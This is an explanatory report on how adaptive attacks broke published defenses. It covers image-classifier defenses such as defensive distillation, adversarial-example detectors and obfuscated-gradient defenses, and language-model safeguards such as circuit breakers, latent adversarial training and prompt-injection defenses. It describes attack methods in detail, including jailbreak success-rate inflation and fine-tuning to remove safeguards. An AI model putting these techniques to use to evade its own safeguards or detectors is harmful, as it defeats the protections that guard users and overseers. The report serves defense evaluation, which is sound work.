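# Adaptive attacks on latent-space defenses: what language-model safety learned from the history of adversarial examples

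## What is an adaptive attack, and what is a latent-space defense?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model err. In the standard case, pixel changes too faint for a person to notice cause an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) to put a photograph in the wrong category. The counterpart for language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to give help it would normally refuse. Researchers have proposed many defenses against both, but most of those published for image classifiers failed once someone designed an attack for that particular defense. Since 2024, several language-model defenses that work on a model's internals have failed in the same way.

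### A gradient attack on a linear classifier

Even a linear classifier can have adversarial examples. It computes a score s(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of input numbers, w is a list of weights, one for each input, and b is a constant. It then decides by the sign of the score, for example "cat" above zero and "dog" below. To lower the score, an attacker needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each input. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. The attacker therefore lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative weight, all by the same small step. Each change lowers the score a little, and the total drop equals the step size times the average absolute value of the weights times the number of inputs.

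If a classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01, moving one input by 0.1 shifts the score by only 0.001. Moving every input by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score shifts it by 1.0. A picture that scored 0.5, on the cat side, then scores −0.5, and the classifier labels it a dog. (Any step above 0.05 would have been enough.) If a coin toss decides the direction for each input instead, the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.03. A classifier can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail against a deliberately chosen change no larger than the noise.

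Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by a quarter of its range in the harmful direction, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read such digits. In a deep network the gradient depends on the input, but a computer with a copy of the network can calculate it quickly. The same one-step method made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. Later attacks repeat the step many times and bring the result back within the permitted range after each one, a procedure called projected gradient descent.

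The example above illustrates how small changes add up, but it does not establish why deep networks have this weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly between an input and its adversarial counterpart. It found instead that the two lay in different linear regions, and that the network was less linear along the direction of attack than along a random one. The attack works on deep networks whether or not the linear explanation is correct.

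### Threat models and Kerckhoffs's principle

The attacker in the example knew the weights and could move every input by 0.1. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, treat it as part of the defense. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker free to change anything could, for instance, alter a picture until it really showed something else. For images, the usual limit is that no pixel may change by more than some small amount. If a defense is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes may be informative about the defense, but it does not refute the claim.

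Outsiders most often misunderstand the part of a threat model that describes what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, internal states and gradients. A black-box attacker may be able to send queries and read the answers, but knows little or nothing else. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call everything in between gray-box in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also concede that black-box attacks are the most practical and that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. Security tests nevertheless assume that the attacker knows a great deal.

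The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The second was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must depend only on the choice of key, and designers should regard everything else as public. Any secret may leak, so a sound system has few secrets and can replace them easily. An army can issue a new key if it loses one, but if its cipher was safe only because nobody understood it, the army has to invent another cipher once the enemy works it out.

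Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning. A defender may keep something secret if they can efficiently replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each query meet both conditions, provided their distribution is public. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

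A second reason to assume a well-informed attacker applies even where an attack is unlikely. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A deliberate search that uses full knowledge of the system may find it quickly, and if the search finds nothing, that is evidence against accidental failures as well as successful attacks. Robustness against a white-box attacker also implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse.

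### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is a fixed attack or prompt set that testers reuse without regard to the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned for the defense under test. White-box access makes adaptation easier but does not guarantee it, since a tester who has the weights may still run only an off-the-shelf attack with its default settings.

Carlini and colleagues consider such a test nearly useless, because the old attack's inventors tuned it on old defenses and it may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the defender of the linear classifier rounds its score to a yes or no. For almost every input, a small enough change now leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to go in. Yet moving each of the 1,000 inputs by 0.1 still overturns the decision. Researchers call gradients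 obfuscated when they mislead or stall an attack even though adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who has read the design can avoid the problem here by taking the gradient of the score before the rounding.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of attack matters. Two of the defenses it tests guard against prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that a language model reads. One defense marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that the testers adapted to the task succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses.

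Attacks can be more or less adaptive, and no checklist can guarantee that a tester has adapted one enough. One successful attack proves that a defense has a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it has none, so the value of a negative result depends on how hard and how cleverly the tester tried. This is awkward for inventors, who must try in earnest to break a defense they have spent months trying to make work.

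### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempted targets on which it succeeds. For a jailbreak, a target is a harmful request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because the rate counts targets, not tries. A tester who allows fifty tries per request, and counts the request as a success if any try works, will report a far higher rate than a tester who allows one.

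Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail at one moment and succeed at the next. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An attack that works 30% of the time therefore has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of succeeding at least once in five tries. Even a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues take the number 392 from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first score was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response, so the scores don't show which method is stronger.

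The formula holds for each request separately, so it can't be applied to an average across requests. If ten requests have an average success rate of 30%, five tries raise the expected rate to 83% when every request succeeds 30% of the time, but leave it at 30% when three requests always succeed and the other seven never do. In their own runs on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the single-try success rate stayed near 20% across most sampling settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose with the amount of randomness because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one. The formula also assumes that tries are independent, so an adaptive attacker who learns from each failure should do better than it predicts.

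A person, or more often another language model, must also judge whether a response counts as a success. Judges make mistakes, and they can err in different directions on different systems. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A gap of ten or fifteen points between two papers may therefore mean very little, but a jump from 1% to 95% on the same benchmark is much harder to attribute to judge error.

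### What a latent-space defense changes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. A series of layers then transforms these lists, and the last layer turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. The lists in between are the model's activations, or latent representations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) writes the model as two functions in sequence, where f turns the text into activations and g turns the activations into probabilities.

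The attack on the linear classifier is harder to apply to such a model because tokens, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. A small step along the gradient from the embedding of "cat" usually lands between token embeddings, at a point that doesn't correspond to any text. Nasr and colleagues still regard gradient attacks on prompts as unreliable, partly for this reason. An embedding-space attack avoids this problem by changing the embeddings directly, without looking for text that would produce them, but an attacker who can only type into a chat window can't use it.

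A model's weights are the numbers that training sets. They stay the same from one input to the next, whereas the activations differ with every input. A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text and then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on narrower material. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Some developers keep the finished weights on their own servers, while others release them for download, which makes the model open-weight. Every user of an open-weight model has white-box access, so it is realistic to assume that an attacker has it. Users can also fine-tune the model themselves, and in a fine-tuning attack they do this to remove its safeguards or recover knowledge that the developer suppressed. A threat model for open weights must therefore cover changes to the model as well as changes to the input.

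A latent-space defense trains or constrains a model's activations rather than only its outputs. The motive, as Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, is that refusal training teaches a model to refuse but leaves the internal states that lead to a harmful answer available to any prompt that gets past the refusal. Three families of these defenses are relevant to the rest of this report.

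- Circuit breakers train a model so that its activations on harmful content move away from their original values, which derails the harmful answer while the model is producing it.
- Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave well while an optimizer perturbs its activations in the worst direction it can find.
- Tamper-resistant training aims to keep a safeguard in place after other people have modified the weights.

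Tamper-resistant training acts on the weights, so it is not strictly a latent-space defense, but it often starts from a safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on dangerous subjects. One such safeguard is RMU, an unlearning method, meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Zou and colleagues describe it as pushing those activations toward a fixed random direction. A tester can attack the weights with further training, or leave them unchanged and try to get around the scrambling with prompts or edits to the activations.

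Zou and colleagues make the bolder claim that circuit breakers work regardless of the kind of attack, because the representation behind a harmful output is the same whatever prompt produced it. If so, a defender only has to cover the harmful outputs and need not foresee every attack. The claim is empirical, but tests on static prompts can hardly settle it, because an adaptive attacker will look for a harmful answer the model can reach through activations that training did not change.

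## How were image-classifier defenses broken between 2014 and 2018?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and posed the search for them as an optimization problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f choose that label:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

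Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The exact problem is too hard to solve for a deep network, so they instead minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and a loss, a number that falls as the network comes to favor the label l. This method found a close adversarial example for every image they tried, and it made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, label a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches. Most later attacks minimize some version of the same sum.

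Random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the pictures hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to 0%. Adversarial examples also transferred between models: those computed for one small network caused a 20.3% error rate on another with fewer units, while larger random noise caused no errors on it. An attacker who can't see inside a model can therefore train a substitute, compute adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original.

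Szegedy and colleagues also tried a precursor to latent adversarial training. They trained a small network on adversarial examples and found that it improved only when they perturbed the output of each layer, not just the image. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. However, they measured ordinary test error, not resistance to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had mixed results with the same idea. When nothing limited the size of a network's activations, training made them very large, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect.

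### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that attackers profit from large gradients, because a small change to the image then changes the output a lot. Their defense, defensive distillation, aimed to make the gradients smaller. It works on the last step of a classifier, which turns one raw score per class, called a logit, into probabilities. This step is the softmax function:

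softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where z is the list of logits and T is a constant called the temperature. A higher temperature gives more even probabilities. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it assigns to each training image (80% a seven and 20% a one, for example). A second network of the same shape then learns to reproduce those probabilities, also at T = 100. Finally, the defender puts the second network to use at T = 1.

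Against existing attacks, defensive distillation lowered the attack success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Papernot and colleagues also found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and took this to explain its success. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also withstood the fast gradient sign method, an existing one-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues.

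Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the attacks failed. Suppose an ordinary network gives the right class a logit 5 higher than a wrong class. The wrong class is then about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, as probable as the right one. The distilled network learns logits roughly 100 times larger, because training divides them by 100 before the softmax. After training, the temperature T is set back to 1 and the logits are no longer divided, so the gap is 500 and the ratio is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic, this ratio rounds to zero, and so does the gradient that the attacks relied on. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation raised the average size of the logits from 5.8 to 482.

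Carlini and Wagner fixed this by dividing the logits by T again while computing the gradient. The division undoes the scaling without changing which logit is largest, so every classification stays the same. With this and two smaller adjustments, the attack that had succeeded 0.45% of the time reached a chosen wrong label for 96.4% of the digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

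A month later they published a stronger attack, which became a standard test. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimize

‖r‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x + r)ᵢ − Z(x + r)ₜ , −κ ),

where Z gives the logits, t is the label the attacker wants and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term measures how far the strongest rival label is ahead of t, and it stops falling once t leads by κ. Because the formula uses logits, it doesn't matter that the probabilities have vanished. The attack and two variants for other measures of distance succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks. Distillation did force somewhat larger changes. The average Euclidean change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, which is nearly double but still too small to see.

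The temperature experiment is the clearest evidence that the original tests had measured the weakness of the attack. Papernot and colleagues reported that the success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, so the defense appeared to get stronger as the temperature rose. With their own attack, Carlini and Wagner found practically no relation between the temperature and how much an image had to change to fool the network (a correlation of −0.05).

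Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network, requiring the wrong label to lead by a large margin κ, and then fed those examples to the distilled network. With κ at 40, practically all of them transferred, although 20 was enough between two ordinary networks. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distillation, and they could not explain why. The defense's inventors accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade it, and proposed a variant.

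### Ten detectors

By 2017 many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers against three attackers: one who didn't know a detector existed, one who knew the method but not the trained detector, and one who knew everything about the detector. Six of the ten did significantly worse than their inventors had believed, even against the unaware attacker. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

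The informed attacker has to fool two systems at once, the classifier and the detector. For several of the methods, Carlini and Wagner merged the two into a single function G, which has one output for each of the N ordinary classes and one more for "adversarial":

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N, and G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ.

The network G combines the classifier's logits, Z_F, with one extra output that depends on the detector's score, Z_D. The score is positive when the detector flags an input as a likely attack. A positive score makes the extra output larger than all the others, and a negative score makes it smaller than the largest of them, so any image that G assigns to an ordinary class has passed the detector. The attackers then ran their usual attack on G as if it were an ordinary network.

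Three of the ten methods read the classifier's hidden layers, so they are the closest forerunners of latent-space defenses. One attached a small detection network to a hidden layer. It caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and falsely flagged 28% of normal images. When they designed the attack to fool the detector as well, it evaded detection completely. The average change to an image rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but remained invisible.

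Another method ran statistical tests on several inner layers in turn and rejected an image if any test failed. Its inventors had reported that the first test caught 80% of adversarial examples without a false alarm. Carlini and Wagner measured 62% with 37% false alarms on MNIST, and the whole series of tests rejected 92% of normal digits. (The inventors had used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, so this is not a repeat of their experiment.)

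The third method compared an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images from the same class. Its inventors expected this layer to capture what a picture shows, so an image with the wrong label should look out of place there. On CIFAR-10, however, 80% of adversarial images looked more typical of their class than the originals had. The method helped somewhat on MNIST. An attacker who knew about the method could still evade it, but the average change to the image rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice.

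Activations depend on the image, so an attacker who can compute gradients can alter the image to steer both the activations and the label. In these cases, a single search could usually find an image that fooled both the classifier and a detector that read its hidden layers.

Some of the other detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. One was based on the finding that adversarial digits have unusual values for certain statistical components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of MNIST images, where the pixels are almost always exactly zero until an attack changes them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

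The detector that held up best ran the network many times, each time with a random selection of units switched off, and flagged images on which the answers varied. The first adaptive attack on it used the merged function and failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner found that the search had stalled because their formula mixed quantities of very different sizes. They rewrote it as an average over many fixed random selections, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times larger than for an unprotected network, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner call this the only one of the ten methods that they did not completely break.

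### Obfuscated gradients and the rounding example

After these results, researchers began testing new defenses against strong multi-step attacks, and some defenses seemed to survive. Anish Athalye, then at MIT, joined Carlini and Wagner to find out why. Their 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many of these defenses had only obfuscated the gradients that the attacks rely on. It describes three kinds of obfuscated gradients (shattered, stochastic, and exploding or vanishing) and gives a way around each.

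A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong, either because a step in the defense jumps instead of changing smoothly or because of numerical errors. Rounding is the simplest case. Suppose the defender of the earlier linear classifier, with 1,000 inputs and weights of size 0.01, now rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the score, instead of rounding the score. The rounded picture scores 0.5, so the classifier labels it a cat. Before rounding, the pixel values are spread evenly between the points where the rounding jumps.

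A naive attack measures how the score changes when a pixel's value rises very slightly. For almost every pixel the score doesn't change, since 0.73 and 0.7301 both round to 0.7. The gradient is zero for the whole picture, so it doesn't indicate how to change the pixels. After 10,000 steps the score is still 0.5, and the tester reports an attack success rate of 0%.

The adaptive attacker keeps the rounding when computing the score but ignores it when computing the gradient. The gradient is then the list of weights, and the attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score. This pushes about a tenth of the pixels, or 100 of them, past a rounding point. Each of these changes by 0.1 after rounding, so the score falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. After six steps the score is −0.1, and the classifier labels the picture a dog although no pixel has moved by more than 0.06. Without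 rounding, the same six steps would also have lowered the score by 1,000 × 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.6, so the rounding gave this picture no protection.

Athalye and colleagues write such a defense as f(g(x)), where g is a preprocessing step that leaves the image nearly as it was. Since g(x) ≈ x, they treat its slope as 1 and use

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂).

The attacker runs the image through the defense and then takes the classifier's gradient at the processed image. In a deep network, this gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Researchers used this attack against two preprocessing defenses, bit-depth reduction (rounding to fewer color values) and JPEG compression.

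The general method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), also covers steps that alter the image more heavily. A network computes its output in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass. The attacker finds a smooth function that resembles the troublesome step and substitutes it on the backward pass only. Substituting it on both passes made the attack much weaker or useless against some defenses, because the attacker was optimizing against a different model from the one under attack.

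### Random and very deep defenses

Some defenses change the image or the network at random each time they classify something. The gradients are then stochastic, and a step that helps against one random draw may do nothing against the next. The answer is to attack the average. If t is a random transformation from a distribution T, the attacker uses

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

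where E is the average over T and t₁ to tₖ are k random draws. This is called expectation over transformation. The attacker needs to know the distribution but not the draw that the defender will use. Against stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly sets some activations to zero, averaging over only ten draws gave a useful gradient.

Gradients can also explode or vanish when a defense runs a long loop before it classifies the image, for instance to replace the image with a similar one that a generative model scores as natural. The gradient of a loop is a product with one factor per pass. If each of 100 passes multiplies the gradient by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it is left, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

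One way around this is reparameterization. The attacker looks for a smooth function h whose outputs the loop g does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and then searches over z instead of over images. The attacker can then use the gradient of f(h(z)) without differentiating the loop. For example, if the defense replaces each image with the closest one that a generator can produce, the generator can serve as h.

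### Nine defenses from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed robustness against white-box attackers. They excluded two that came with mathematical guarantees, which left nine. Seven of these relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The attacks stayed within each defense's own threat model, so they refute the original claims.

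| Defense | What it does | Gradients | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Checks how an image's activations lie among their neighbors | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
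| Stochastic activation pruning | Sets random activations to zero | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward what a generative model finds likely | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generator's closest match | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
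| Adversarial training | Trains the classifier on adversarial examples | Not obfuscated | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples made for an earlier network | Not obfuscated | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the datasets and the permitted changes differ. The figures are for each defense alone, although some were proposed for use with adversarial training. Local intrinsic dimensionality may not belong in the count, because its inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defense. Without it, five of the eight defenses were completely broken. Defense-GAN, the partial break, did better partly because of a flaw. Athalye and colleagues used reparameterization to find adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would have passed these images on unchanged, but the real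 version searches imprecisely and altered them enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

Thermometer encoding shows how a weak attack can undermine a defense's training as well as its evaluation. The encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000 in a ten-level code, which was supposed to disrupt the linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Its inventors also trained the network on adversarial examples from an attack they designed for such codes, and reported 80% accuracy under that attack. But the attack could not use the gradients effectively, so the network had learned to resist only a weak attack. BPDA cut accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

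Other papers had considered the kind of attack that later broke their defense, but dismissed it. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing and padding, tested an attack averaged over a few fixed patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. It called an attack over many more patterns "computationally *impossible*". Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at each step and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. "PixelDefend" had ruled out backpropagating through its long loop because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. BPDA avoided backpropagating through the loop and reduced accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%.

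### Warning signs

A tester can often notice obfuscated gradients without knowing what causes them. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms, each of which breaks an ordering that should hold when an attack works properly:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps. The longer attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
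- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails to reach 100% success. With no limit any classifier should fail, so a lower rate points to a failure of the search.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.

Several of these symptoms were visible in the defenses' original evaluations. Adversarial examples transferred from another network cut thermometer encoding's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. An unlimited attack on Defense-GAN fooled the most vulnerable version only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. However, a flawed attack doesn't always produce these symptoms, and they don't show how to repair it.

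Local intrinsic dimensionality had even been tested against an adaptive attack. Its inventors added the detector's score to the attack's loss, set no limit on how much the image could change, and recorded 0% success, which they took as evidence that the method is hard to evade. The score depends on which other images are an image's nearest neighbors. The attack failed because gradient descent pulled the image toward its current neighbors without accounting for how those neighbors change as the image moves. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

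## Why did defenses tested with adaptive attacks still fail, and what held up?

The team that proposed local intrinsic dimensionality as a defense had tested it with an adaptive attack, but the attack was poor. By 2020 it had become common for defenses to fail this way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that almost no new defenses were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they selected from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but they reported every defense they chose. The teams behind twelve of the defenses confirmed the findings, and the team behind the thirteenth did not reply.

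Four of the thirteen papers contained no explicit adaptive test, so their failure is unsurprising. The other nine are more instructive because their inventors had tried to test adaptively, as critics asked. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the defenses using only well-known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

### Three adaptive attacks that missed

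"The Odds are Odd" detects adversarial images by adding random noise to them. Its inventors assumed that noise disturbs an adversarial image more than a normal one. If y is the class that the classifier chose and i is a rival class, the detector computes

E[z(x + η)ᵢ − z(x + η)ᵧ] + (z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ),

where z gives the logits and E is the average over the noise η. The sum measures how much of its lead the chosen class loses when the noise comes in, and the detector rejects the image if the loss is too large.

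Suppose noise reduces the chosen class's lead in a normal photograph from 8 to 7, a loss of 1. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes might give the wrong class a lead of 0.1, which noise turns into a deficit of 5, a loss of 5.1. An attack that makes the wrong class as strong as possible might give it a lead of 40, which noise cuts to 20, a loss of 20. A detector that allows a loss of up to 3 catches both attacks, the first because its lead is too small to survive the noise and the second because its lead is so large that it shrinks by far more than normal.

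The inventors' adaptive attack belonged to the second type. It averaged over the noise, which made the wrong label more stable but left its lead abnormally large. They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and searched for a change that minimized

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂².

The altered image x′ then had the logits of a normal image, including a normal lead. The detector caught 17% of these images. When the testers also averaged this new objective over the noise, the detector caught none, even though it rejects some normal images by mistake.

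The same idea works on hidden layers. Another of the thirteen defenses, a generative classifier, first passed each image through part of an existing network. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until the resulting activations resembled those of an image from another class, and the attack succeeded every time. Any later step that relies only on those activations has little information to distinguish the two images.

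A second defense, Mixup Inference, blends each image with random others in a 60 to 40 ratio and averages the logits over fifteen blends. Its inventors tested it on a network with 42.5% accuracy under attack, and reported that blending raised this to about 57%. Their adaptive attack ran an ordinary attack several times and averaged the resulting images. None of those runs accounted for the blending, so the attack averaged the results of failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over fresh blends at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, almost the same as without the defense. The original paper's appendix had described something close to this stronger attack, but the released code contained the weaker one.

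The third case is the only one of the thirteen that concerns speech. The Temporal Dependency detector transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. Its inventors tried three adaptive attacks. One was nearly right because it tried to control both transcripts at once, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on how much the recording could change, which is a warning sign of a faulty attack.

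Tramèr and colleagues could not find the fault because the inventors had not released the attack's code, so they wrote their own version. It steered the short transcript toward the beginning of the phrase the attacker wanted. Steering it toward the beginning of the current full transcript would have set the attack's two goals against each other. The new attack always fooled both the transcriber and the detector. The median change to the recording was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended system.

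### Why no single attack would have been enough

The inventors had made quite different mistakes when attacking their own defenses. The next table adds four defenses from the same study, all tested on CIFAR-10 but with different limits on the attacker.

| Defense | What the original test missed | Accuracy reported | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Gradients were valid only over tiny distances, so the attack had to average over a wider area | 50% | 0.16% |
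| Error-correcting codes | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradients | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | The attack stopped after ten small steps | 48% | 0% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | The attack tried to fool the detectors for all classes when one was enough | 30% | 11% |

Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem: for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it and still isn't robust. Rounding, for example, stops an attack that follows gradients. An attack that only compares the model's outputs can get past rounding, but the versions available in 2019 did poorly against randomized models. Similarly, a longer search breaks the third defense but doesn't help against the noise detector if the search targets an image with an abnormal lead. Averaging over random draws broke Mixup Inference, but the noise detector's inventors also averaged when they attacked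 their own defense, and their attack failed because they kept the wrong objective.

An adaptive attack designed for one defense is a poor template for attacking another. One of the thirteen papers proposed a defense that accepted an image if its label survived random noise and a short search could find a different label nearby. The paper tested this defense with an attack that combined four objectives and used BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function on the backward pass, for two steps without usable gradients. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial image and moved it back toward the original until it met both conditions. Their attack reduced accuracy to below 1% without BPDA.

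They do give advice that applies widely, such as attacking the whole defense at once, concentrating on the parts that matter, and choosing an objective that corresponds to success. But they knowingly ignored the last recommendation when they broke EMPIR, a defense that takes a majority vote among three networks. They averaged the networks' probabilities, although an attacker needs to fool only two of the three.

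### Rules for testing, and their limits

Carlini and colleagues had already turned many such failures into a checklist in 2019. Besides a precise threat model and an adaptive attack, it asks for checks that can reveal a faulty attack:

- Release the code and the trained model. The testers of the 2018 defenses had spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them.
- Report accuracy on normal inputs, including how many the defense rejects by mistake.
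- Raise the permitted change until the attack always succeeds, and plot the success rate along the way.
- Double the number of steps, and check that the success rate no longer rises.
- Try different kinds of attack, including one that uses no gradients, one that transfers examples from a similar model, and random noise. Don't test only with the attack used in training.
- Test the attack on an undefended model, where it should succeed.
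- Combine attacks image by image. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, the attacker's success rate is 100%, not 50%.

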